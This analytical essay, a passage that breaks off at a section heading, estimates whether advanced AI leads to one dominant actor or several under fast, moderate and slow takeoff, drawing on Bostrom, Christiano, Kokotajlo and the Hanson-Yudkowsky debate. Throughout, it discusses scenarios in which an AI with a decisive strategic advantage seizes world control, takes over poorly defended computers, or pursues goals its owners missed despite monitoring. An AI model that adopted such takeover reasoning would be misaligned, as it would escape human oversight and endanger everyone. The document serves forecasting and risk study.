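# How likely is one actor to dominate after advanced AI? Estimates under fast, moderate and slow takeoff

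## What is being estimated: one dominant actor or several, and how fast AI improves

Advanced AI could leave one company, state, coalition or AI system with so much power that nobody could stop it from shaping the world's future. Writers on the subject call this a unipolar outcome. Advanced AI could also lead to a multipolar outcome, in which several actors are each strong enough to keep the others from taking over. For about twenty years, these writers have argued over which outcome is more likely and how much the answer depends on the speed of AI progress. Much of their vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about machines that far exceed human ability in nearly every field.

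Some of these writers estimate the probability of one outcome or the other, but their numbers are hard to compare because the writers define their terms differently. Forecasts of when AI will match human workers have the same problem. In a RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a survey whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They conclude that definitions explain part of the disagreement among forecasters. The rest is substantive, since people with the same training and data still reach very different conclusions.

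### One actor or several

Political scientists use "unipolar" in a weaker sense than people do in the AI debate. *The Foundations of Political Realism* (2019) explains that a unipolar system has one state significantly more powerful than the others, and a bipolar system has two. The 1990s were unipolar in this sense, even though the United States could not have imposed its will on Russia or China by force. In the AI debate, a unipolar outcome requires one actor to have that power.

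Bostrom calls this power a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and defines it as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination (quoted in *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group notes on his book). Whether an actor has a DSA depends on its opponents. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve nothing today. Domination may also be a much higher bar than destruction. Two nuclear powers can each destroy the other, for example, but neither can make the other obey. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a stricter standard, requiring effective countermeasures against every possible move by an opponent. A forecaster using that definition should give a DSA a lower probability than one who only asks whether the leader would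 probably win.

The word "singleton" concerns a different question, which is how the world is run. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all be singletons. He also allows for singletons without a ruler. All advanced cultures might come to hold the same values, or a moral code might spread because its followers favour one another, until everyone else would benefit from joining. A singleton can include a great variety of people with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. On his account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms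 races.

Sources also differ in what they count. *The polarity problem* counts superintelligences, calling a scenario unipolar if one shapes the future and multipolar if more than one does. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* counts nations. Raemon and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, call a scenario multipolar when no single AI or agent takes over the world, which does not settle what to count. Suppose two competing American companies were both far ahead of every developer abroad. There would be one pole if we counted states and two if we counted companies. If the US government then took over both companies, the second count would fall to one, even though the AI systems had not changed. Alliances can also change the count. *The Foundations of Political Realism* compares two groups of agents with identical distributions of power, one unipolar and the other bipolar because their alliances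 differ.

### Having an advantage, using it and measuring it

A forecaster who gives 30% to "one actor dominates" may mean that some actor will be able to take over, or that some actor will actually do it. The two come apart whenever a leader holds back. In symbols:

P(singleton) = P(DSA) × P(the holder uses it to form a singleton, given a DSA) + P(a singleton forms some other way)

If, for illustration, the chance of a DSA is 50% and the chance that its holder uses it to form a singleton is 60%, the chance of a singleton formed this way is 30%. Singletons formed by agreement would add to that. Two people who agree on these numbers could therefore report 50% and 30%, if one is estimating the chance of a DSA and the other the chance of a singleton formed this way.

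The middle term, the chance that an actor with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) uses it to dominate, depends on who that actor is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a blunt way to use a DSA, in which the leader stops all other AI programs by threat or military force and makes its position permanent. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* considers it implausible that several groups would each hold a DSA at different times and not use it to entrench their influence. According to Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, a superintelligence with a DSA would be more likely than a human group to use it to form a singleton. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) reports a reason for this, which is that whatever deters a human organisation from seizing power may not deter an AI as much. The same paper argues that a singleton is still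 not certain, because the AI may never gain a large enough advantage.

The nearest historical case is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945, which readers debated under Grace's post. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities while it built more bombs. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing a very large part of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. A third argued that a government facing even odds of hegemony and destruction would probably decline the gamble, but an AI less averse to risk might take it. Grace added that even if the United States had won this way, a small group inside it would still have found it hard to dominate. The exchange settles little about 1945, but it illustrates a problem with the middle term of the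 formula, which is that when a leader refrains, nobody finds out whether it had a DSA.

Forecasting platforms need a criterion that a referee can check. Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) is scheduled to resolve in January 2050, when somebody will have to decide whether the world has one top-level agency or many. Share of world output is the obvious proxy, since statisticians already estimate output, but it can mislead in both directions. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Grace's post, thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking the world's resources without being punished, so it would have the output without the power. Conversely, another reader suggested that a project might need to control only the armies of the northern hemisphere. An output threshold would miss that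 project, at least until it had reorganised the economy.

### Borderline cases

The definitions conflict most openly over treaties. If the major powers agreed to put all advanced AI under one body that could enforce its rules and suppress any challenger, the result would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even without conquest. Yet *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* cites international treaties as a reason the world might stay multipolar, because they could halt self-improving machines before any of them reached a DSA. These claims can both be right because they concern different kinds of treaty. The world remains multipolar if each state keeps the means to defy the agreement, but it is unipolar if one agency can overrule them all, and the definition of a unipolar outcome used here counts a coalition as one actor. If a survey question uses the word "unipolar" without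 mentioning agreement, some respondents will picture a coup and others a stronger United Nations.

A leader that gives up its advantage is harder to classify. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed handing nuclear technology to a multilateral organisation under the United Nations. According to a reader of Grace's post, the Soviet Union refused because the communist states were a minority there and would have been outvoted. Had it accepted, the United States would have given up its lead. It makes sense to call an outcome multipolar when the leader gives up the means of domination, for instance by sharing its technology until others can resist. If the leader keeps those means and promises restraint, the outcome should count as unipolar in a forecast about the ability to dominate, but not, or at least not yet, in a forecast about the use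 of that ability.

Whether many copies of one AI amount to one dominant actor depends on who controls them. Grace observes that all the instances of an AI program might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different parties across society control them. She calls this the usual outcome for technological developments. One company's model could therefore do most of the world's thinking in a multipolar world. There would instead be one dominant actor if the instances pursued a common aim regardless of their owners' wishes, or if the developer kept a way to command them all.

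Finally, a balance of power could hold for a while and then fail. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* does not rule out a singleton after a multipolar period, through shifts in power among the developers or the machines, or through terrorism. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each decade of multipolarity carries a 10% chance of collapse into permanent domination. The chance of collapse is then 41% within fifty years and 65% within a hundred. Two forecasters who agree on everything should therefore give different answers if one is asked about the years just after superintelligence and the other about the long run.

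In an early long-run estimate, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, partly because of the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He thought better surveillance and lie detection might help a singleton form, while wider use of cryptography might make some kinds harder to establish. He set no deadline, and AI is only one of several routes in his argument, so his estimate shouldn't be compared directly with a forecast for 2050.

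### Two scales of takeoff speed

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Its speed matters for the estimates because it affects how much advantage a given lead provides, whether that lead is in calendar time or in ideas that rivals do not yet have.

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. But a takeoff's start and end are hard to date. An AI that outdoes mathematicians but fails at running an office has no obvious date of reaching human level, so people who watched the same events could disagree by years about how long the takeoff lasted.

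Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth, without reference to human-level AI. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Daniel Kokotajlo quotes the test alongside Bostrom's scale in a note for the research group AI Impacts. An economy must grow by about 19% a year to double in four years. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than two decades, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be an upheaval.

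Kokotajlo also asked whether a takeoff faster than "slow" would be unprecedented. He searched estimates of gross world product going back to prehistory for cases where output doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier in four times that number. He found two. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, but the records for that period are sparse and he is less sure of this case. The Industrial Revolution does not meet the test. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be very rare but not unprecedented, though the precedents are based on rough guesses about ancient economies.

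Bostrom's and Christiano's scales can classify the same takeoff very differently. If AI passes from human level to superintelligence within a year, and world output doubles in that year, the takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale, whatever else happens. On Christiano's scale, the classification depends on how fast output grew in the years before. If businesses had already put AI systems of less than human ability to work on a large scale, and output had grown by 20% a year for four years, it would have slightly more than doubled before the takeoff, and the takeoff would be slow. If output had instead grown by 3% a year, it would have risen by about 13% over those four years, and the same takeoff would be fast.

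*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that the opposite mismatch is also possible. AI could improve gradually for a long time while its share of the economy stays tiny, then affect output only when it is close to transformative, so the technical progress would be slow but the economic change fast. A reply to the post, evidently by Christiano, gives a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 100, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about 1, so the total had grown from 101 to 200 over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output carries it past a full doubling. Tripling is therefore close to the border between slow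 and fast takeoff. If AI output instead grows fourfold a year, the total rises by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, which makes it a fast takeoff.

The reply then lists reasons why reality might be slower than the model. Humans and AIs may be worth more together than apart, and new computers take time to build even when labour is abundant. However, AI developers may reinvest much of their AI labour in further AI research, which could speed up progress. The writer raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by the output test, from 30% to 40–50%, with nearly all of it on cases close to the threshold. He gave less than 10% to a really abrupt jump. These probabilities are about the speed of takeoff and don't cover who ends up in charge.

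In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo himself lists Christiano's test among the uses of output figures that he rejects or would at least hedge with warnings. Measured output depends on a basket of goods. If AI cuts the cost of half the basket to a tenth and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole basket costs 55% of what it did. If the cut is to a ten-thousandth, the basket still costs about 50%, so a thousandfold difference in what the machines can do barely changes the measurement. This is a serious weakness for the question of domination, because an actor might gain a decisive strategic advantage through cyberweapons or military research long before statisticians saw anything unusual. Christiano's test has the advantage that people can apply it afterwards and more or less agree on the answer. The reply concedes that some ways of valuing AI research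 would probably make a takeoff fast, while other plausible ways would make it slow.

### Combining conditional estimates

A person who thinks that speed matters can give a separate probability of a unipolar outcome for each speed. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions of this sort, though they have policy choices in mind more than takeoff speeds. To get back to a single figure one weights each conditional probability by the probability of its speed and adds up:

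P(unipolar) = P(unipolar | fast) × P(fast) + P(unipolar | moderate) × P(moderate) + P(unipolar | slow) × P(slow)

The vertical bar means "given". The speed categories must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. In an invented example, the chances of a fast, moderate and slow takeoff on Bostrom's scale are 20%, 50% and 30%, and the chances of a unipolar outcome under each are 80%, 40% and 10%. The products are 16%, 20% and 3%, which add up to a 39% chance of a unipolar outcome. About half of that total comes from moderate takeoffs, although domination is twice as likely under a fast one.

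Changing one input at a time by ten percentage points shows which inputs matter. The probabilities of the different speeds must sum to 100%, so in each of the last three rows, ten points move from one speed to another.

| Change to the invented example | P(unipolar) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 39% | – |
| Unipolar chance under fast takeoff: 80% to 90% | 41% | +2 |
| Unipolar chance under moderate takeoff: 40% to 50% | 44% | +5 |
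| Unipolar chance under slow takeoff: 10% to 20% | 42% | +3 |
| Ten points from moderate to fast takeoff | 43% | +4 |
| Ten points from slow to moderate takeoff | 42% | +3 |
| Ten points from slow to fast takeoff | 46% | +7 |

Moving probability from slow to fast takeoff changes the total chance that one actor dominates more than moving it between any other two speeds, because the conditional chances for slow and fast takeoff are furthest apart. Of the conditional chances, the one for moderate takeoff affects the total most, because moderate takeoff is the most likely speed in these estimates. Raising that chance from 0% to 100% would raise the total from 19% to 69%. Treating it as certain that one actor dominates after a fast takeoff would raise the total only from 39% to 43%.

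The calculation goes wrong when its probabilities rely on different definitions of takeoff speed. Christiano's 40–50% for a "fast" takeoff covers many cases that last months or years, which Bostrom would call moderate. If the example used 45% as the chance of a takeoff lasting minutes to days, and the probabilities of the other two speeds were reduced in proportion, the total would rise to 52%, even though the 45% is based on a different meaning of "fast".

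*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* treats existential catastrophe as a third stable outcome, beside the unipolar and multipolar ones. If the chance of a unipolar outcome is 39%, the remaining 61% is therefore split between a multipolar outcome and catastrophe. Estimates for either of the first two outcomes will be higher if they are conditional on humanity avoiding catastrophe.

Even on a single scale, each class covers a wide range of speeds. A "moderate" takeoff can last two months or nine years, and few people would expect the same politics in both cases. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of domination at 60% in moderate takeoffs of under a year and 20% in longer ones, and thinks the two equally likely. Their estimate for moderate takeoffs overall is then 40%. A second forecaster who accepts both figures but thinks three-quarters of moderate takeoffs would last longer than a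 year would estimate 30%.

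## Bostrom's argument that a fast takeoff favours a single project

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) gives the standard argument that a fast takeoff would leave one project in charge. The argument has four premises. Rival projects to develop an important technology usually succeed months or years apart. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence in less time than that, the leader completes its takeoff before any rival begins one. Even in a longer takeoff, a modest lead can grow enormously once an AI does most of the work of improving itself. And whoever gains a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) this way has reasons to use it, especially if the winner is itself an AI.

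Bostrom gives no odds for any of this. He uses phrases such as "highly unlikely", and says in the preface that he chose each of these qualifiers with care. He also warns there that many of the book's points are probably wrong.

### How far apart rivals finish

China was the only producer of silk for over two thousand years, and Europeans took more than a thousand years to learn how to make porcelain. Such gaps have shrunk as knowledge has spread faster. Bostrom compares six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced each other to develop in the twentieth century.

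| Technology | Approximate gap between first and second |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently targeted warheads | 60 months |

Bostrom concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. Three of the six gaps are four months or less and the other three are at least three years, so the median of 20 months is not close to any of them. The figures also depend on what counts as catching up. Bostrom's table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, only a year after the American one. A gap of 36 months makes sense if catching up means testing the more advanced two-stage bomb, which the Soviet Union did in November 1955.

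All six were state programmes that built heavy hardware in secret, so they are doubtful comparisons for AI. Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may be a closer match. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, and academics discovered the same ideas in 1976 and 1978, so the gap was again several years. Large software projects might be closer still, but he found the gaps between them hard to measure because firms release software in instalments and rival products do different things.

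Bostrom expects some gap between the leader and its followers to remain unless the rivals deliberately coordinate, because one project will have better staff or better luck. Followers can narrow the gap by spying on the leader, reading what it publishes and learning from its success that the goal is achievable. But a rival that has bet on an inferior approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch everything the leader does. Bostrom adds that a follower who drops too far behind may no longer be able to use the leader's discoveries. An AI in the lead might also keep secrets better than a company can, since it has no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire.

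*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* objects that secrecy protects a leader only from copying, since rivals who share a scientific background can make the same discovery on their own. This seems right, and it means that good security slows followers down but doesn't determine how far behind they are.

### What Bostrom says of each speed

Bostrom then compares these gaps with the length of the takeoff. In this chapter, a fast takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, and a slow one lasts many years or decades. Both ranges differ slightly from those in the previous chapter. He thinks two projects are highly unlikely to be close enough to go through a fast takeoff at the same time. He thinks a moderate takeoff could easily involve either one project or several at once. In a slow takeoff, he thinks several projects are highly likely to go through it in parallel, and he finds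 it plausible that none would ever gain an overwhelming lead.

These phrases describe whether two takeoffs overlap, not the odds that one project dominates. Bostrom argues that one project can win even when they do overlap. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its nearest rival. In the first nine months, the AI reaches what he calls the crossover, where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. In the last three, it goes from there to strong superintelligence. The leader would finish in month 12, three months before the rival reached the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a DSA, even though the two takeoffs overlapped for six months.

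Bostrom's phrase "could easily go either way" describes whether takeoffs overlap, so turning it into a 50% chance of a unipolar outcome would misstate his view. If the chance of overlap is 50%, and a project that goes through takeoff alone always gains a DSA, then the chance of a DSA is above 50%, because some of the overlapping cases also produce one. Bostrom also judges a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. His overall view therefore seems to lean towards a DSA, though he doesn't say how far.

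### Growth that feeds on itself

The year-long example works only if progress speeds up sharply near the end. Bostrom expects this because of a simple model in which an AI's rate of improvement equals the effort and skill that go into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. The effort comes from the AI itself, the project's staff and the rest of the world. The AI's own share is small before the crossover, but afterwards each improvement adds substantially to the effort behind the next one.

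In one of his worked cases, outside effort stays constant at c and improvement gets easier in proportion to the AI's capability, I. The two phases are then:

dI/dt = c × I (before the AI contributes)

dI/dt = (c + I) × I (from the crossover on)

Bostrom sets c so that capability doubles every 18 months in the first phase. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months.

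Bostrom applies these equations to one project, but they can also show how a lead over a rival changes. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. Until the crossover, the leader is about 26% more capable than its rival. By the time the leader has grown a thousandfold, it is about 260 times as capable as its rival. With a one-month lead, the advantage grows from 4% to a factor of about 40. The advantage grows even though the lead in time is constant, because a more capable AI can do more in the same period.

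Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration, and he notes that growth would have to slow as the AI approached physical limits. If the leader levels off, a rival on the same path reaches the same level six months later, so the leader has about six months to turn a huge advantage into a permanent one.

Two comments on Grace's reading-group post bear on this premise. Grace points out that most of an AI's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast and that a project should not expect to pull away early. Christiano accepts that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, particularly if they surprised most of the world, but otherwise sees little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He adds that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times as productive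 would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at ten thousand times it would have only a modest share of world output. Output is not the same as capability, but a thousandfold gain is less obviously decisive when the project starts out very small.

The last premise is about motive. Bostrom argues that aversion to risk might stop a government from seizing power but not an AI. He adds that revolutions often disappoint the people who start them, and that conspirators must fear each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can do the same to the remaining 25. A single AI would not have this problem. Bostrom also argues that a large enough technological lead would make domination easy for anyone. This claim matters more here because it also applies to companies and governments.

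### Lead against duration

A simple model, offered purely as an illustration, shows how much of the conclusion comes from the lead and how much from the speed. Suppose the lead follows an exponential distribution, so that short leads are common and very long ones are rare. Suppose also that the front-runner wins only if it finishes its takeoff before the runner-up starts. If the takeoff lasts T and the median lead is m, then:

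P(front-runner wins) = 2^(−T/m)

| Length of takeoff | Median lead of 1 month | Median lead of 6 months | Median lead of 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 85% | 97% | 99% |
| 6 months | 2% | 50% | 81% |
| 1 year | 0.02% | 25% | 66% |
| 5 years | practically 0% | 0.1% | 12.5% |

The last column uses the median of Bostrom's six cases. A six-month takeoff, which is moderate on his scale, gives a probability between 2% and 81%, depending on the lead. The result depends only on the ratio of the takeoff's length (T) to the median lead (m), so a one-week takeoff with a median lead of one week gives 50%, as does a five-year takeoff with a median lead of five years. Inferring a single winner from takeoff speed therefore requires an assumption about the lead.

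The winning condition is stricter than Bostrom's. In his year-long example, the front-runner needs to finish before its rival reaches the crossover, which takes a lead of just over three months. Using his condition raises the front-runner's chance of winning from 25% to 71% if the median lead is six months, and from 0.02% to 12.5% if it is one month. The length of the final, explosive stretch may therefore matter more than the length of the whole takeoff, and a takeoff that Bostrom would call slow could still produce one winner if most of the progress came at the end.

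The condition may also need to be stricter, because an AI could become superintelligent in a week and still need much longer to build anything that lets it dominate. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that gain new capabilities by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents choose better hypotheses but can't run each test any faster. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time in a digital setting, where each test took one unit, and in 902 units in a physical setting, where each test took 100.

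Luuk partly assumes this result, because no amount of intelligence can shorten a test in the simulation, though a clever enough AI might find quicker experiments or do without them. He also accepts that the limit is weaker for work done entirely on computers, such as a cyberattack. But if a leader needs a year of laboratory work after a one-week takeoff, T in the model should be about a year. With a median lead of six months, the chance of a single winner then drops from 97% to about 25%, because a rival has time to build its own superintelligence.

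The number of pursuers also matters. If their arrival times are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, the median lead is inversely proportional to the number of pursuers. Going from one pursuer to six would cut a median lead of six months to one month, and the chance of a single winner in a six-month takeoff from 50% to 2%. Real projects copy each other and hire each other's staff, so their arrival times are not independent, but more pursuers probably still shorten the lead and make a single winner less likely.

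### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Six years before Bostrom's book, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether one project could improve its AI so quickly that it left everyone else behind. They called this "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts from late 2008, along with later material.

Yudkowsky's version of the argument relies almost entirely on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and then uses its greater ability to improve itself further. In a 2008 passage that Luuk quotes, Yudkowsky starts from the premise that self-improvement, once past a critical point, reaches superintelligence in "weeks or less". If takeoff is that short, a lead of a month or more is enough, and how much longer the lead is hardly matters.

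Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that develops a set of tools that help to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself, then emerges with costs low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have had a better head start on such an important technology, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. The tools had not made even that team radically productive. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually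 come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also said that the gap between the best competitor and the rest widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when one win makes the next easier, and narrows when information leaks, when rivals share standards, and when firms need one another's products. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more, which he thought was a good sign for the future.

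Yudkowsky agreed with every item on the list but thought it incomplete. He added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further progress. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage, which builds on earlier wins, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He also pointed out that an AI that seizes poorly defended computers can keep other AIs off them, whereas many people can use the same good design. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

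Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it first appears. People had to think of and build each improvement, so his team never came near Bostrom's crossover, and its history isn't evidence of how fast progress would be afterwards. That history is more relevant to progress before the crossover. If getting there takes thousands of small insights from many firms, those firms will probably get there at about the same time. In the model, Yudkowsky's argument implies a short T and Hanson's implies a short m. Both could be right, in which case the outcome depends on which is shorter.

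Hanson also disagreed about T. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries. Christiano similarly forecast gradual progress among many rivals. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases a common form of the objection, which adds that one project is very unlikely to out-innovate the rest of the world and that coalitions would form against any front-runner.

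### The odds that the two have put in writing

Hanson recalls in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* that he gave foom a "much lower probability" than Yudkowsky did, but this comparison includes no number for either of them. Yudkowsky's 2008 premise includes a length of time but no probability.

In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson put the probability of one scenario at "much less than one percent". The scenario requires an advance that is unusually large, improves abilities across the board and stays secret within one project for a long time. Hanson considers each of these features rare and the combination rarer. But the scenario also requires the AI to become an agent, its goals to change radically as it grows, and its owners to miss the change despite heavy testing and monitoring.

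Hanson's probability of a unipolar outcome could therefore be much higher than his figure for the whole scenario. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one project has a 5% chance of pulling far ahead, and that if it does, the rest of the scenario has a 2% chance of following. The whole scenario then has a probability of 0.1%, which fits Hanson's words, but the chance of one project pulling far ahead is fifty times higher. Hanson's figure also excludes the case where the owners keep control of their AI, in which they might dominate the world themselves.

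Hanson also doubts a specific route to domination rather than domination in general. He describes a "local" explosion, in which one AI and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a world scale (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). His objection is strongest against such a team. It is weaker against a government or a very large company, which could start with a sizeable share of the world's researchers and computers and would need to outgrow everyone else by a much smaller factor.

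### Several comparable systems at once

Even a takeoff of a few days might produce several superintelligences, though only if rivals began their takeoffs within days of each other. Bostrom thinks this is highly unlikely, given the usual gaps between competing projects. But those gaps come from projects that each had to solve a long series of problems. If every major developer is waiting for the same idea and somebody publishes it, they could all begin in the same week. Bostrom says that a small project is more likely to make the final breakthrough if most earlier progress is public, and the same openness would help its rivals follow.

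The model can account for this objection. Suppose that a one-week takeoff has a 30% chance of starting from a discovery that everyone gets at once, in which case the median lead is one day. Otherwise the median lead is six months, as before. The front-runner's chance of winning then falls from 97% to 68%, and almost all of that 68% comes from cases in which the discovery stayed private. The objection therefore weakens the inference from a fast takeoff to a single winner in proportion to how likely a shared start is. A secret discovery would strengthen the inference by making the takeoff fast and the lead long.

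AI systems completed at about the same time may also be able to resist each other. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* argues that a system just short of superintelligence might resist one that is just past it, and that developing a defence usually takes less time than achieving domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* argues that many prediction problems get harder so quickly as they grow that extra computing power improves predictions only slightly, so an AI might need orders of magnitude more power than its rivals to be sure of defeating them. But the paper allows that a leader who gets close to a decisive advantage by luck might make it permanent before the others catch up.

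A gap of a few days would be too short for this unless growth after the crossover were extremely fast. In the two-project version of Bostrom's equations, a one-week lead puts the leader only about ten times ahead of its rival by the time the leader has improved a thousandfold. If the whole process ran a hundred times faster, a lead of less than two hours would have the same effect, and a one-week lead would be longer than the entire climb from the crossover. A faster takeoff therefore makes a near-tie less likely, though it also leaves the leader less time to act before a rival arrives.

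Finally, several systems could emerge inside a single project. A developer that has trained one superintelligence could train further versions with slightly different aims. Bostrom assumes that the leading AI's makers build it with perfectly loyal parts, but versions with different aims might bargain or fight among themselves. This would make a singleton less certain, but it would do little to help anyone outside the project, who would still face a group of systems far more advanced than their own.

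## Kokotajlo's estimate of at least 30% under slow takeoff, and his correction

Bostrom's argument is weakest for takeoffs that last for years, since rivals then have time to catch up. In a 2019 post for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project might still pull far enough ahead to dominate. He assumed, following a slogan of Christiano's, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He gave a "30%+ chance" that a single AI project, or a single AI, will have the ability to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) in that scenario. His estimate is valuable because few published probabilities depend on takeoff speed, but he later found a serious mistake in the argument behind it.

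### What the 30% covers

Kokotajlo was estimating the chance that some project could dominate, whether or not it did. He thought the leading project's AI might take over the world if it had the wrong goals, but he did not expect a human group to do so. He thought a project with a well-behaved AI might hold back and, for example, help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

Kokotajlo calls this a soft takeoff, and many people would call it slow, but it is moderate on Bostrom's scale. Historians often date the Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to 1840, so the same amount of change at 10 to 100 times the speed would take between ten months and eight years. In a calculation that uses Bostrom's categories, the 30% therefore belongs under moderate takeoff and doesn't apply to a takeoff that lasts for decades.

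Kokotajlo did not calculate the 30% from smaller probabilities. His argument requires that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, that some project get such a lead, and that it keep the lead while everything speeds up. If these three conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 67% for there to be a 30% chance that all three hold. He described the post as an argument by analogy, and at best one argument among many.

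### A thirty-year lead in war

To compare the military strength of states, Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo ratings that chess players use. Leaving draws aside, the difference between two ratings, d, gives the probability that the stronger player wins:

P(stronger side wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On the Elo scale, a player 400 points ahead wins about 91% of the time. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany was about 400 points stronger than Poland in 1939. He put the Axis powers about 300 points below the rest of the world combined in 1941, which gives them a 15% chance of victory. He thought that if the whole of Germany in 1939 had appeared in 1910, it would have been about 400 points stronger than all the countries of 1910 combined. He claimed that several times in the past three centuries, the strongest state was at least 400 points stronger than the whole world had been thirty years earlier.

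Kokotajlo's evidence is mostly about weapons. One iron-hulled steamship of 1860 could have defeated the best fleets of 1850 together. A fighter plane could keep shooting down aircraft thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. Small, technologically advanced countries also conquered much larger ones in the colonial period. He reasoned that if a thirty-year lead was enough then, 3 years should be enough when technology advances 10 times as fast, and 0.3 years, or just under four months, when it advances 100 times as fast.

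One reader of the post objected that an industrial army depends on trade and suppliers. Germany in 1939 lacked the reserves of fuel and munitions to finish conquering western Europe, and the Europe of 1910 could not have produced enough fuel or good enough steel to make up the shortfall, so the tanks would have run out of petrol. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, or reorganised its industry within a year or two and then conquered the world. He later conceded he might be wrong. The objection applies to AI because a company with designs decades ahead of everyone else's would still have to buy machinery, materials and power from less advanced suppliers, who could refuse to sell.

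The same reader suggested the American invasion of Afghanistan as a test. Most of the serious weapons in the country dated from the war against the Soviet Union, which ended in 1989, yet the United States suffered a political defeat. A technological lead that wins battles may not be enough to control a country, let alone the world.

Another reader pointed out that the thirty-year figure was based on great powers, which start with a large share of the world's resources. A project that spends a billion dollars a year has about a hundred-thousandth of world output, so it would have to double about 17 times to match the world. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with an even smaller fraction of the region's income and population, and ruled all of it three years later. But Cortés had many thousands of local allies, so his success may owe as much to politics as to technology.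 Kokotajlo accepted that smaller actors need longer leads. He guessed that the Estonia of 2020 could probably have conquered the world of 1920, but was less sure about the world of 1970.

### How one project might keep its lead

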